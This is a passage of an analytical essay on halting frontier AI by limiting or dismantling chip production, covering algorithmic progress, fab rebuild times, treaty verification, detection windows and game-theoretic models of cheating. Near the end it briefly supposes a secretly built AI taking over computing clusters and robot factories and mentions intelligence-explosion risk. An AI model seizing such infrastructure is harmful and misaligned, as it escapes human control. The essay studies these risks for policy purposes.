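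They found most of the missing gain by changing the scale of the training runs. The LSTM, an older design, reads text one token at a time. The transformer replaced it after 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gap. By this estimate, 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, both of which matter more in larger runs.

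Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. Their analysis also stops at 2023, and developers have since gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers it likely that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, but finds no conclusive evidence.

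In two separate calculations, efficiency improves about 1.9-fold a year when training compute is held fixed. Forethought cites a projection from Gundlach's team that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew (3.5-fold a year), but would have risen only 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

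The two results agree partly by luck. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the invention of the transformer, which can't be repeated, whereas Patel and Han started after the transformer and found most of their gain in data. They also warn that careful data selection may help large models less than small ones. Both calculations concern runs between a hundred million and a billion times smaller than the 10²⁷ FLOP that 100,000 hidden chips could do in less than a year. A covert project of that size could already use methods that work only at large scale, and would miss only those that need an even larger scale.

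Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the correction to be small because he thinks AI companies probably compare each new model with the previous generation, when training runs were perhaps a third as large, rather than with the methods of ten years ago. In his invented example, holding compute fixed lowers the year's gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold.

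If chips were scarce, researchers would also have more reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the field may have found so many large-scale methods because it was scaling up. Any large-scale methods researchers found during a shortage would go unused until someone had enough chips to run them, so AI capabilities could jump suddenly once the first rebuilt plants were producing chips.

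### Research needs chips too

To find out whether an idea works, researchers usually have to train something. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A covert project with as much research labour as today's industry but only 1% of its research compute would progress at about an eighth of the industry's pace, so g = 6 would become 1.25. If it also had only a tenth of the labour, g would be below 1.1. The exponents are rough, and nobody has tested them on a cut this large. Still, they suggest that a project working entirely alone would improve its methods very slowly.

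AI could make up for some of the lost compute if it chose experiments better than people do. But to fully offset a hundredfold loss, it would have to learn as much from one experiment as researchers now learn from a hundred of the same size.

AI would probably get better at this only slowly under a halt, because a covert project would start with the best model it had kept and would have to improve on it by itself. Good judgment also can't replace scale entirely. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method that helps only in large runs can look mediocre, or even harmful, in small ones. The project would therefore sometimes have to commit a large share of its chips to testing a method that might fail.

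AI labour would also use chips, leaving fewer for the AI researchers' experiments. This trade-off would constrain a project with 100,000 chips more than a company with millions.

### What a halt cannot undo

An agreement can stop people from training new models, but the old ones remain. A trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Open-weight models, by the estimate mentioned earlier, were only six to eight months behind the leaders in September 2026. Governments could order companies to delete the leading models, but a state that meant to cheat would keep a copy and could resume from the best model it had saved.

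Saved models would also give a covert project a good starting point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A covert project with a good base model could look for similar gains without repeating the pretraining, though it would still need compute for the reinforcement learning.

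It could also train a new model on a saved model's answers, which developers call distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the work that went into the older model. Their sixfold rate therefore excludes this shortcut, which would be open to anyone with a saved model.

Methods are easier to preserve than models. Thousands of papers describe the transformer and its refinements, and no treaty could recall them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that companies keep some of their best methods secret, and outsiders would find those harder to recover. Secrecy would be little obstacle to the United States, which could ask the people who developed the methods, or to China, to the extent that its own companies are close to the frontier. A third country would be further behind. As with chip-making,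 some of this knowledge would fade as people retired, but a training method is largely computer code, which is easier to preserve than a manual skill such as mirror polishing.

### Limiting research, or only compute

According to Forethought, MIRI's draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also bans research into better algorithms, a measure that its drafters admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think the ban is necessary because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models after 4.2 years. At 1.9-fold a year, it would take 7.2 years.

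Forethought argues that the case for a research ban is weaker if most gains depend on scale, because a firm cap on training runs would then slow algorithmic progress by itself. Not needing one would be a great advantage, because a research ban has to cover what people write, discuss and try out on a few machines. Enforcing it would probably require the kind of monitoring of ordinary life that Krueger hoped to avoid by dismantling the plants.

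A cap on individual runs leaves a large gap, because developers could still spend the rest of their chips on experiments. Lorica reports that Anthropic objected to a limit on pretraining because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better ways to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that as algorithms improve, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of compute, or monitor a great deal of it from the start.

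*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes restricting the experiments directly. Companies would log what every chip was doing and cut the share used for research into more capable AI, in one example from 66% to 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, this would slow software progress by about 40%, reducing g from 6 to 2.9. The effect is fairly modest for such a large cut in research compute because the researchers are still there. Removing nearly all the chips would slow progress much more.

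The AI Futures Project's Plan A does nearly the opposite. By Forethought's account, training runs would keep growing, from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, while governments slowed algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make good methods more obvious. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so somebody would have noticed the advantage by now. Plan A would also make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors are watching every group of chips large enough to use them. backslashN points out that this assumption is already doubtful if 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model.

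If an agreement limited only compute, researchers everywhere could keep improving methods with the chips it allowed, and a covert project could use whatever they published. Under a research ban, the project would have to discover any improvements itself. The table applies this to a project with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents.

| Conditions | Assumed g | System needing 10²⁸ FLOP today | System needing 10²⁹ FLOP today |
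| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and research keep growing as now | 6 | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| No new chips, open research continues | 2 | 3.9 years | 7.2 years |
| No new chips, only the covert project does research | 1.25 | 7 years | 17 years |

The second and third rates are judgments. The second is close to the measured rates for small training runs and somewhat below Davidson's example. The third is the rate for a project with 1% of today's research compute and all of today's research labour, an assumption that favours the cheater. If the ban worked, it would add about three years in one column and ten in the other, so it could matter as much as the choice between closing the fabs and dismantling the whole equipment industry. It would add almost nothing for a system that needs only 10²⁷ FLOP, because the hidden chips could train it with methods that everyone already has.

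A narrower law might get much of the same benefit. Governments could ban large experiments to find methods that reduce the compute needed for training, and ban publishing such methods, without restricting most other computer science. Small groups would still make discoveries in private, but a covert project would have a harder time collecting them.

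## Checking that nobody is rebuilding

A long rebuild time gives other states warning only if they notice the rebuilding. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), argues that rival states could verify a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips "with ease" because advanced chip production is so costly, large and fragile. According to the paper, governments could use existing technology to spot new fabs and confirm that old ones have shut, but inspecting working fabs and controlling equipment would take significant effort.

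Optimism about detecting a leading-edge fab on open ground is reasonable, but a state that wants chips for one training run could use a much smaller facility.

### From declaration to destruction

Verification would start with each state listing its chip plants and the machines in them. In the AI agreement that Baker sketches, states report the location, type and serial number of both chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors could compare these lists with the suppliers' sales records. This should work best for EUV machines, because ASML sold all of the roughly 350 in use, so inspectors should notice a missing one within weeks. Three companies have sold DUV machines over several decades, and owners have resold many of them, so checking them could take months and leave gaps. China's newest DUV machines would appear only in Chinese records.

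MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives states 120 days to register every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and requires an update every 90 days. Its article on chip production sets no such deadline for plants or machines, and it leaves many definitions to an unwritten annex.

Even an accurate list of sites can mislead inspectors. Baker recounts that before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Chip plants could hide work in a similar way. SemiAnalysis reports that an overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs, so they work as one continuous clean room. Inspectors who could enter only one of those buildings might see only part of a process and think it harmless.

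Satellite images can confirm within days that a fab has been demolished, but not whether the machines were inside. Inspectors would have to check each machine's serial number and watch workers break up its mirrors and light source. A team that watched the destruction of one EUV machine a day would need about a year for all of them, and several teams could finish in a few months. States have done something similar under the Chemical Weapons Convention, declaring 97 production facilities and verifiably destroying most of them. Spare parts would be harder to account for, because no one knows how many there should be.

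The electricity use of a closed but intact fab gives some indication of what is happening inside. However, cleaning and cooling the air takes a large part of a fab's power, and an owner who wanted to preserve the machines would keep those systems on. Inspectors could easily tell an abandoned fab from a busy one by its power use, but they might miss a few test wafers. Seals and cameras would be better at detecting such small runs. The IAEA already maintains over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and inspectors who received the camera data daily would notice a broken seal almost at once.

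The draft treaty ends monitoring of a plant once inspectors are satisfied that its owner has decommissioned or repurposed it. That makes sense for a demolished fab, but a repurposed one may keep most of its machines and could switch back. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) allowed inspections of former missile plants for 13 years.

### Large signs and small ones

A leading-edge fab is hard to hide while it is being built, because construction takes one to two years and each EUV machine fills a convoy of trucks. A plant processing 20,000 wafers a month also draws about 55 megawatts, assuming each wafer takes about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, a reasonable round figure for an advanced process. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which infrared satellites can detect. Baker notes that in winter, analysts can also look for roofs where snow doesn't build up.

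By the same arithmetic, a line processing 1,000 wafers a month would draw only about 3 megawatts, plus whatever its clean room needs when idle. Many ordinary factories use more. The 29,000 H100s the line could make would need about 40 megawatts to run, so the data center would be easier to find than the fab. But by the time the data center was running, the state would already have its chips and might be only 100 days from a finished model.

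Converting an older plant changes almost nothing visible from outside, because the building and power lines are already there and trucks already come and go. Inspectors could look instead for purchases of extra etching and deposition machines, orders for new masks, and wafers that spend longer in the plant because they need more exposures. They could also examine finished chips under a microscope, since AI processors contain large repeating blocks of multipliers that phone chips mostly lack.

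Even visible purchases can be hard to interpret. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, Chinese chipmakers expanded production with older DUV machines far faster than American policymakers had anticipated. Policymakers had trouble predicting what SMIC, one of those chipmakers, could do with the machines, and satellites would not have helped them.

Research laboratories are probably the hardest to find. Reuters described China's EUV prototype in December 2025, most of a year after the team had completed it and about six years after the recruitment drive began. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. The United States was also slow to accuse Russia of breaking the INF treaty, doing so about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. Baker still considers the monitoring adequate, because the missile may not have been identifiable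 before its later tests and Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of them five years after the accusation.

The times in this table are judgments based on those few cases.

| Activity | Main signs | Time to detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading-edge fab on a new site | Construction, power lines, heat, EUV deliveries | 6–18 months |
| Small production line in an ordinary building | Purchases of specialised machines, missing engineers | 1–4 years |
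| Converted older plant, inspectors on site | New machines and masks, unusual wafers | Weeks to a few months |
| Converted older plant, no inspectors | Equipment orders, informants | 1–3 years, perhaps after the chips exist |
| Laboratory rebuilding EUV | Recruitment, orders for lasers and mirrors | 3–6 years |

### Watching the suppliers and their former staff

Governments could also watch the few companies able to make critical parts. Under the draft treaty, nobody could transfer equipment for making AI chips to another member state without the consent of the treaty's executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Sales to non-members would normally be refused. But members could freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips, and a DUV machine that prints phone processors can also print AI processors. So the rule would have little effect until someone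 decided how to classify DUV machines.

If the equipment makers were gone, monitors would need to watch their former suppliers and companies that do related work, such as makers of industrial lasers, telescope mirrors and mask blanks. An order for an EUV-quality mirror would be very suspicious if no legal customer for one existed. Sellers required to report such orders could alert monitors within weeks, but this check would miss a state that made its own parts.

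Engineers are harder to track because there are so many. The main AI hardware companies have about a million employees, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial, according to the draft treaty. The treaty would ban research into better ways of making AI chips, but its commentary suggests monitoring chip companies rather than individual engineers, since a small group couldn't build a fab alone. If the industry were thoroughly dismantled, there would be no companies left to monitor, so governments would need to stay in touch with the few thousand crucial people directly.

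Paying former ASML and Zeiss engineers might be a better way to keep track of them than spying on them. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. A similar fund for the engineers would give them a reason to report where they worked, and its staff would notice if several light-source specialists dropped out in the same year. A state could still recruit people who had left the fund for ordinary reasons, or train new engineers.

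Inspectors would probably depend on tips. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites. Intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In the fourth country, Iraq, inspectors had special powers after it lost a war. The draft treaty also tries to encourage insiders to come forward, with anonymous reporting and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

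Inspectors following up a tip would find it harder to identify an emptied chip plant than an emptied nuclear site. Uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify long afterwards, and the IAEA found them at three undeclared Iranian sites. A chip plant leaves chemicals that many legitimate factories also use. But no one could remove an EUV machine within the 24 hours' notice that the draft allows, especially since observers could search vehicles leaving the site.

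### Running, closed or dismantled

Under Plan A, the fabs keep running. The United States and China tell the few companies that make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors and inspectors to check. Astral Codex Ten says controlling the chip supply is easy because so few plants are involved. But according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, despite sales controls. Plan A should do better, because TSMC's plants had no inspectors looking for this, but inspectors would have to catch very small diversions. A 7 nm plant that processes 20,000 wafers a month could make 29,000 H100-equivalents from about 4,800 wafers, or 2% of its yearly output.

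A plant's owner could also understate its yield. Suppose the whole plant makes AI processors, each a third as fast as an H100, and 35% of them work. If the owner reported 30% and kept the unreported chips, it would gain 60,000 a month, enough for the training run in about six weeks. To prevent this, inspectors would need to test the rejected chips themselves or watch them being destroyed.

Baker proposes overlapping checks for working fabs: instruments on the machines to count production, records of material purchases, continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the building, and surveys for hidden rooms. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which examines how outsiders could trust a fab's products, also finds that no single technique is enough, and recommends the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

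Closing the fabs but leaving them intact makes the inspectors' job simpler, because nothing should move. It also makes the agreement quick to reverse. Renesas restarted its fire-damaged plant within a month, and a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to process. If the owner had kept the clean rooms running and the staff available, a closed plant could probably make enough chips in 6 to 12 months. After ten years of closure it might need several years, because parts would have aged and people would have left. Disputes over Iran's stored centrifuges, where estimates ranged from 45 days to three years, suggest that governments would disagree about how long a restart would take.

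| Design | What inspectors still have to check | Time to 29,000 H100-equivalents if a state openly reverses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants running, chips tracked | Every wafer, chip and customer; use of the chips | None if it seizes existing data centers; a few months for new chips |
| Plants closed but intact | Seals, cameras, power use; new or converted plants elsewhere | 6–12 months at first, longer as plants and skills decay |
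| Fabs dismantled, equipment makers kept | New fabs, equipment sales, older plants | 2–3 years |
| Equipment makers dismantled too | Older plants, laboratories, former staff, spare parts | 5–8 years, or 7–13 if records and teams are gone |

The last two rows assume that no 7 nm plants remain. If any do, the time falls to 8 to 10 months. Under all the designs, chips hidden before the agreement would also remain, and inspecting fabs would not find them.

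In the first two designs, a state breaking out openly would have to expel the inspectors, so everyone would know within a day. After dismantling, there may be no inspectors on site. Other states would have much more time, but they would have to look for rebuilding in places they had never inspected.

MIRI's own draft treaty would let chip production continue under monitoring and stop it only at plants that inspectors can't monitor. The council could cap total output so that no state builds up spare capacity. MIRI accepts that a state without chips or a chip industry might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. Although it wants AI development halted for decades, it doubts that the longer warning is clearly worth giving up AI chips. That judgment depends on monitoring working as well as MIRI hopes.

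The draft also requires a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, to give up or disable its AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment. A state that refused could restart intact plants before the year was over.

### What inspections would cost

Nuclear inspections cost little compared with chipmaking. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests had a verification budget of about $100 million in 2020, roughly half the price of one new EUV machine. Baker estimates that inspections for an agreement on large-scale AI training, including the disruption to businesses, would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less. The estimate is rough and assumes that nobody can get around the rules by using ordinary chips. Inspectors would also have to check the older plants that could be converted, but there are probably only several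 dozen, and the IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities.

Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle. A fab's settings are its owner's most valuable secrets, and the inspectors might come from a country with a rival company. In nuclear negotiations, countries that led an industry worried most about spying, and Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality. Under the eventual rules, inspectors were escorted everywhere and their equipment was searched on arrival. When Russians and Americans counted each other's warheads, soft covers hid the warheads' shapes. Inspectors could count a fab's machines and wafers without seeing the settings, though examining chips under a microscope would reveal more than a manufacturer would like.

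Dismantling avoids much of this, because an empty site has no secrets. It doesn't help with plants that stay open to make chips for phones and cars, or with suspicious sites that may turn out to be military. For those, the draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. But the executive council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

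Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states can expand later. The first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors, and states extended them to secret sites after the failure in Iraq. A shared register of EUV machines could be the starting point for chips. It would reveal few secrets, and ASML could supply most of the data.

### How much warning would be left

Suppose a state has agreed to give up its fabs but secretly builds a small leading-edge line, disguised as a factory for electronic parts. Other states have to notice it, confirm what it is, agree on what to do and wait for the response to work. The draft treaty's formal deadlines are short: 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, 5 days to explain, and 24 hours to open a site. The steps without deadlines would take most of the time. The figures below are judgments, in months.

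| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice something suspicious | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Confirm it with other intelligence | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ask for an explanation and inspect | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Agree that it is a violation and choose a response | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Response takes effect | 0.5 (air strike) | 6 | 12 (sanctions) |
| Total | 9 | 31 | 63 |

The next table subtracts these totals from the time needed to make 29,000 H100-equivalents. A negative number means the response would come too late.

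| Case | Rebuild time | Left after fast response | Left after middle response | Left after slow response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: fabs lost | 2–3 years | 15 to 27 months | −7 to 5 months | −39 to −27 months |
| B: equipment makers lost too | 5–8 years | 51 to 87 months | 29 to 65 months | −3 to 33 months |
| C: rebuilding starts soon after dismantling | 7–13 years | 75 to 147 months | 53 to 125 months | 21 to 93 months |

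In case A, the agreement is safe only if other states notice early and act fast. In case B, it is safe if they notice and act at an average speed, and in case C, even if they are slow. These margins are somewhat pessimistic, because the rebuild times assume a coalition, and a single state working in secret would need longer. But in cases B and C, the early years of rebuilding would be spent in laboratories, where detection is slowest. If other states took six years to notice, the slow total would be 99 months, longer than the longest rebuild time in case B.

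A longer project also gives each detection method more chances to work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that no single method is foolproof but several together can cover one another's weaknesses. Suppose that each year satellites have a 20% chance of revealing the small line, purchase records 10% and informants 10%. The chance that all three miss it in any year is 65%. If other states need a year to decide and respond, they must notice a two-year project in its first year, and would be too late 65% of the time. They would be too late 18% of the time for a five-year project and 7% for a seven-year project. The real benefit would be smaller, because a state that was good at hiding its purchases would probably be good at silencing informants too.

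A working 7 nm plant without EUV would need only 8 to 10 months to make the chips, so even the fast response, which takes nine months, might come too late. If inspectors lived at the plant and noticed the change within a month, the total response time would fall to four months. An agreement that dismantled the EUV industry but left such plants open would therefore need permanent inspectors in each of them.

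## Whether a long rebuild time keeps an agreement stable

Early warning of a violation helps only if other states use the time to stop it. They might instead start rebuilding too, turning one state's cheating into a race. Nuclear strategists have argued about this risk for decades, because people would still know how to make nuclear weapons after a treaty had abolished them.

### Can factories deter factories?

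In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell argued that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would make abolishing them safer. If one country broke the treaty and built weapons, the countries it threatened would build their own, so the cheater would gain no lasting advantage. Schell wanted the treaty to let countries keep an agreed level of readiness to rebuild. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation," he wrote (quoted in Ford 2010, *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*).

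A 1946 American government study similarly proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants and spread them among the major countries. The authority could not have stopped a country from seizing the plants on its own soil, but other countries could have responded by seizing the plants on theirs.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), expected the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons to make crises worse. Once a major war seemed likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding. Each would hurry to finish first, because the winner could bomb its rivals' plants or demand that they surrender. Countries would therefore keep their rebuilding plans ready to start at short notice and practise them.

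Ford, a former American envoy on nuclear nonproliferation, found the replies to this objection weak. Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on such "virtual" arsenals, thought countries were unlikely to adopt plans to fire weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford answered that the faster country would have strong reasons to strike, whatever its official plans, unless the slower country's plants were invulnerable. Bruce Blair, another supporter of virtual arsenals, argued that the first rebuilt weapons would make the rest of the race more stable, but Ford pointed out that this is an argument for keeping some weapons all along.

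Ford still saw some value in the idea. Since the Cold War, the United States has reduced its arsenal partly by relying on reserve warheads and on the ability to produce more.

Applied to chips, Schell's argument favours closing the plants rather than dismantling them. If the United States and China both had intact fabs that could restart within a year, neither could expect a long lead from cheating. But in Schelling's account, a quick restart also makes a crisis dangerous. He thought India might need a few weeks or less to make a bomb. A state that had to re-create the chip equipment makers would need at least five years, so no government would have to decide overnight whether to bomb the plants it was building.

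*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) traces Schelling's argument to the belief that nuclear weapons are so powerful that governments in a major crisis would find them irresistible. Governments might find superintelligence even more tempting, but a half-built chip plant is of no use in a crisis that ends within a month. A long war could leave enough time to finish the plant. The United States took about five years to build its first bombs and finished them before the Second World War ended.

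Schell's remedy would also work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. Two nuclear-armed countries can deter each other, so rearming restores a balance. Two countries that rebuilt their chip plants and raced to superintelligence would instead bring back the danger that led them to sign the agreement.

### How the response window shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan modelled a pause between two rival countries, the leader in AI and a follower six months behind. Both promise to stop improving their AI, but either could continue in secret.

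Gan first calculates how long the follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. Copying closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap shrinks. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the start, about 4.4. This gives roughly 16 months. In the full model, the time falls to 12 months because the follower's compute also grows and its better models help with research. The leader has those 12 months to respond, provided it can restart its own development at once.

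A country that cheats is betting that nobody will notice in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. When one country discovers the other's cheating in time, it restarts its own development, and both end up racing. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. That chance depends on the discovery rate m (per month) and the window w (in months):

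chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

With a 12-month window, monitors need a rate of 0.032, which means they would take 31 months on average to discover a violation.

Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and monitoring at rate m reduces that gain by 27 × m, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

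In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months even while both countries comply. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discovery rate needed | Does cooperation hold? | Window if compute stopped growing in that month (months, inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes | 15.1 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes | 12.6 |
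| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes | 10.4 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes | 8.3 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No | 6.6 |

The window falls below the limit in month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The date depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends in month 10.9.

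The last column is inferred from Gan's equations, not reported in the paper. The window shrinks only because compute grows. If the world stopped adding AI chips when the pause began, the window would stay at about 15 months, and by this test the agreement could last indefinitely. If it stopped after two years, the window would stay at 6.6 months, which is slightly too short. So a halt to chip production works best at the beginning of a pause.

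Algorithms could still improve. Suppose researchers outside the two programmes halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, and each halving helped a cheater as much as doubling its chips. Under the same equations, cooperation would then end after about three and a half years.

In this model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would still let a country that cheated anyway succeed 68% of the time. If monitors had 12 months to discover the cheating, cutting that to 10% would require six times the discovery rate, at more than three times the cost that either country would accept. If they had 41 months, both countries would accept the cost. A state that had to re-create the equipment makers would take longer than 41 months to rebuild, which is a strong argument for dismantling. But the argument fails if the state has kept enough chips to cheat without rebuilding.

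The threat to restart must also be believable, and the fear of AI that makes governments want a pause makes that threat less believable. Gan ran the model with the risks from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting than to restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Restarting becomes worthwhile only after six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

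### The dry tinder objection

Plan A lets compute keep growing while governments hold back software. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the extra chips to dry tinder, because they would make any later intelligence explosion faster. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without Plan A would therefore be 25 times as fast and take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

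Unused algorithms would add to the danger. An international body would forbid the riskiest published algorithms, and a cheater could start using them all at once.

How much a faster intelligence explosion matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If the explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up would change little. But a shortage of compute might have prevented the explosion, leaving the risk at perhaps 10%. In that case, Plan A could make things much worse.

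Plan A relies on the threat to destroy a cheater's data centers. Each country's data centers would be within the other's reach, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them permission. Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. The attacker would have to destroy the cheater's fabs and robot factories as well as its data centers, or the cheater could rebuild quickly, and the attacker would lose its own to retaliation. By 2040, these facilities would make up most of the physical economy.

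China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. If both sides destroyed everything in reach, only chips in storage would remain, and the American share of those is ten times China's.

Davidson leans towards stopping hardware instead, though he isn't sure which approach is safer. Governments would ban the production of AI chips and the construction of fabs, then let capabilities grow slowly through better software. They could easily change course later by allowing more chips, whereas destroying data centers that companies already depend on would be very hard. The main drawback is for safety research, because with less compute developers may have to use smaller models whose reasoning nobody can follow, rather than large models that reason in readable text. Better software also leaks to covert projects more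 easily than hardware does, so Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that work only with large numbers of chips.

His halt would keep the stock of chips from growing, but it would leave today's chips in place, along with fabs that could soon restart. Dismantling the fabs would remove much more of the danger, at a much higher cost.

### Hidden projects in a world without chips

In the online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project said its main worry about dismantling was that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs might gain a large advantage in a world without chips. Under Plan A, the same project would gain little, because everyone else would have far more GPUs. The group imagined a 2040 in which the economy had recovered, talks on restarting AI were making no progress, and a covert project had made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and was a few years from automating AI research.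 The group did not think either plan was obviously better.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued in 1960 that a few hidden bombs matter little when both sides have large arsenals but could be decisive when nobody else has any. Similarly, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be 0.2% of the world's stock today, but they would equal a fifth of what was left if an agreement removed 99% of all chips.

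The commenter who had proposed dismantling first answered that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industry wouldn't want a covert project. Another participant objected that each side could still gain power by building AI slightly more capable than the treaty allowed, however low the limit. The commenter replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. Iran's nuclear programme partly supports both views. Iran built two enrichment plants in secret, but it stayed within the limits of the 2015 deal for more than three years.

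The commenter also expected other countries to bomb a covert project if spies discovered it, and put the chance of discovery at over 70%. That is well above the 32% needed for deterrence in Gan's example, if the discovery came in time. But the estimate is only a guess, and it leaves up to a 30% chance that the project would go unnoticed. If two countries each ran a covert project with a 30% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that at least one did would be about half.

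The best answer is that the project would need factories, robots and more chips to turn its AI into military power, and other countries would notice it building them in a world that had none. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could instead take over existing computing clusters and robot factories. This answer is much weaker if the AI could do serious harm without much industry. A report by IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that current models can already design working viral genomes.

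Governments could also keep a monitored reserve of chips for defence, as Kahn's argument suggests. If the reserve held 5 million H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of 100,000 would be only 2% as large. But a country could seize the part of the reserve on its own soil and immediately have enough chips for a large training run. A larger reserve makes an agreement less dependent on finding hidden chips, but it also reduces the protection that a long rebuild time gives.

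### Who would rebuild first

Rebuild times are rarely equal, and the difference between them matters as much as their length. If nobody stops the violator:

violator's lead = rival's rebuild time + time the rival takes to notice − violator's rebuild time

| Violator's rebuild time | Rival's rebuild time | Rival notices after | Violator's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
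| 6 years | 6 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 3 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 years | 9 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 9 years | 6 years | 1.5 years | None: the rival finishes 1.5 years earlier |

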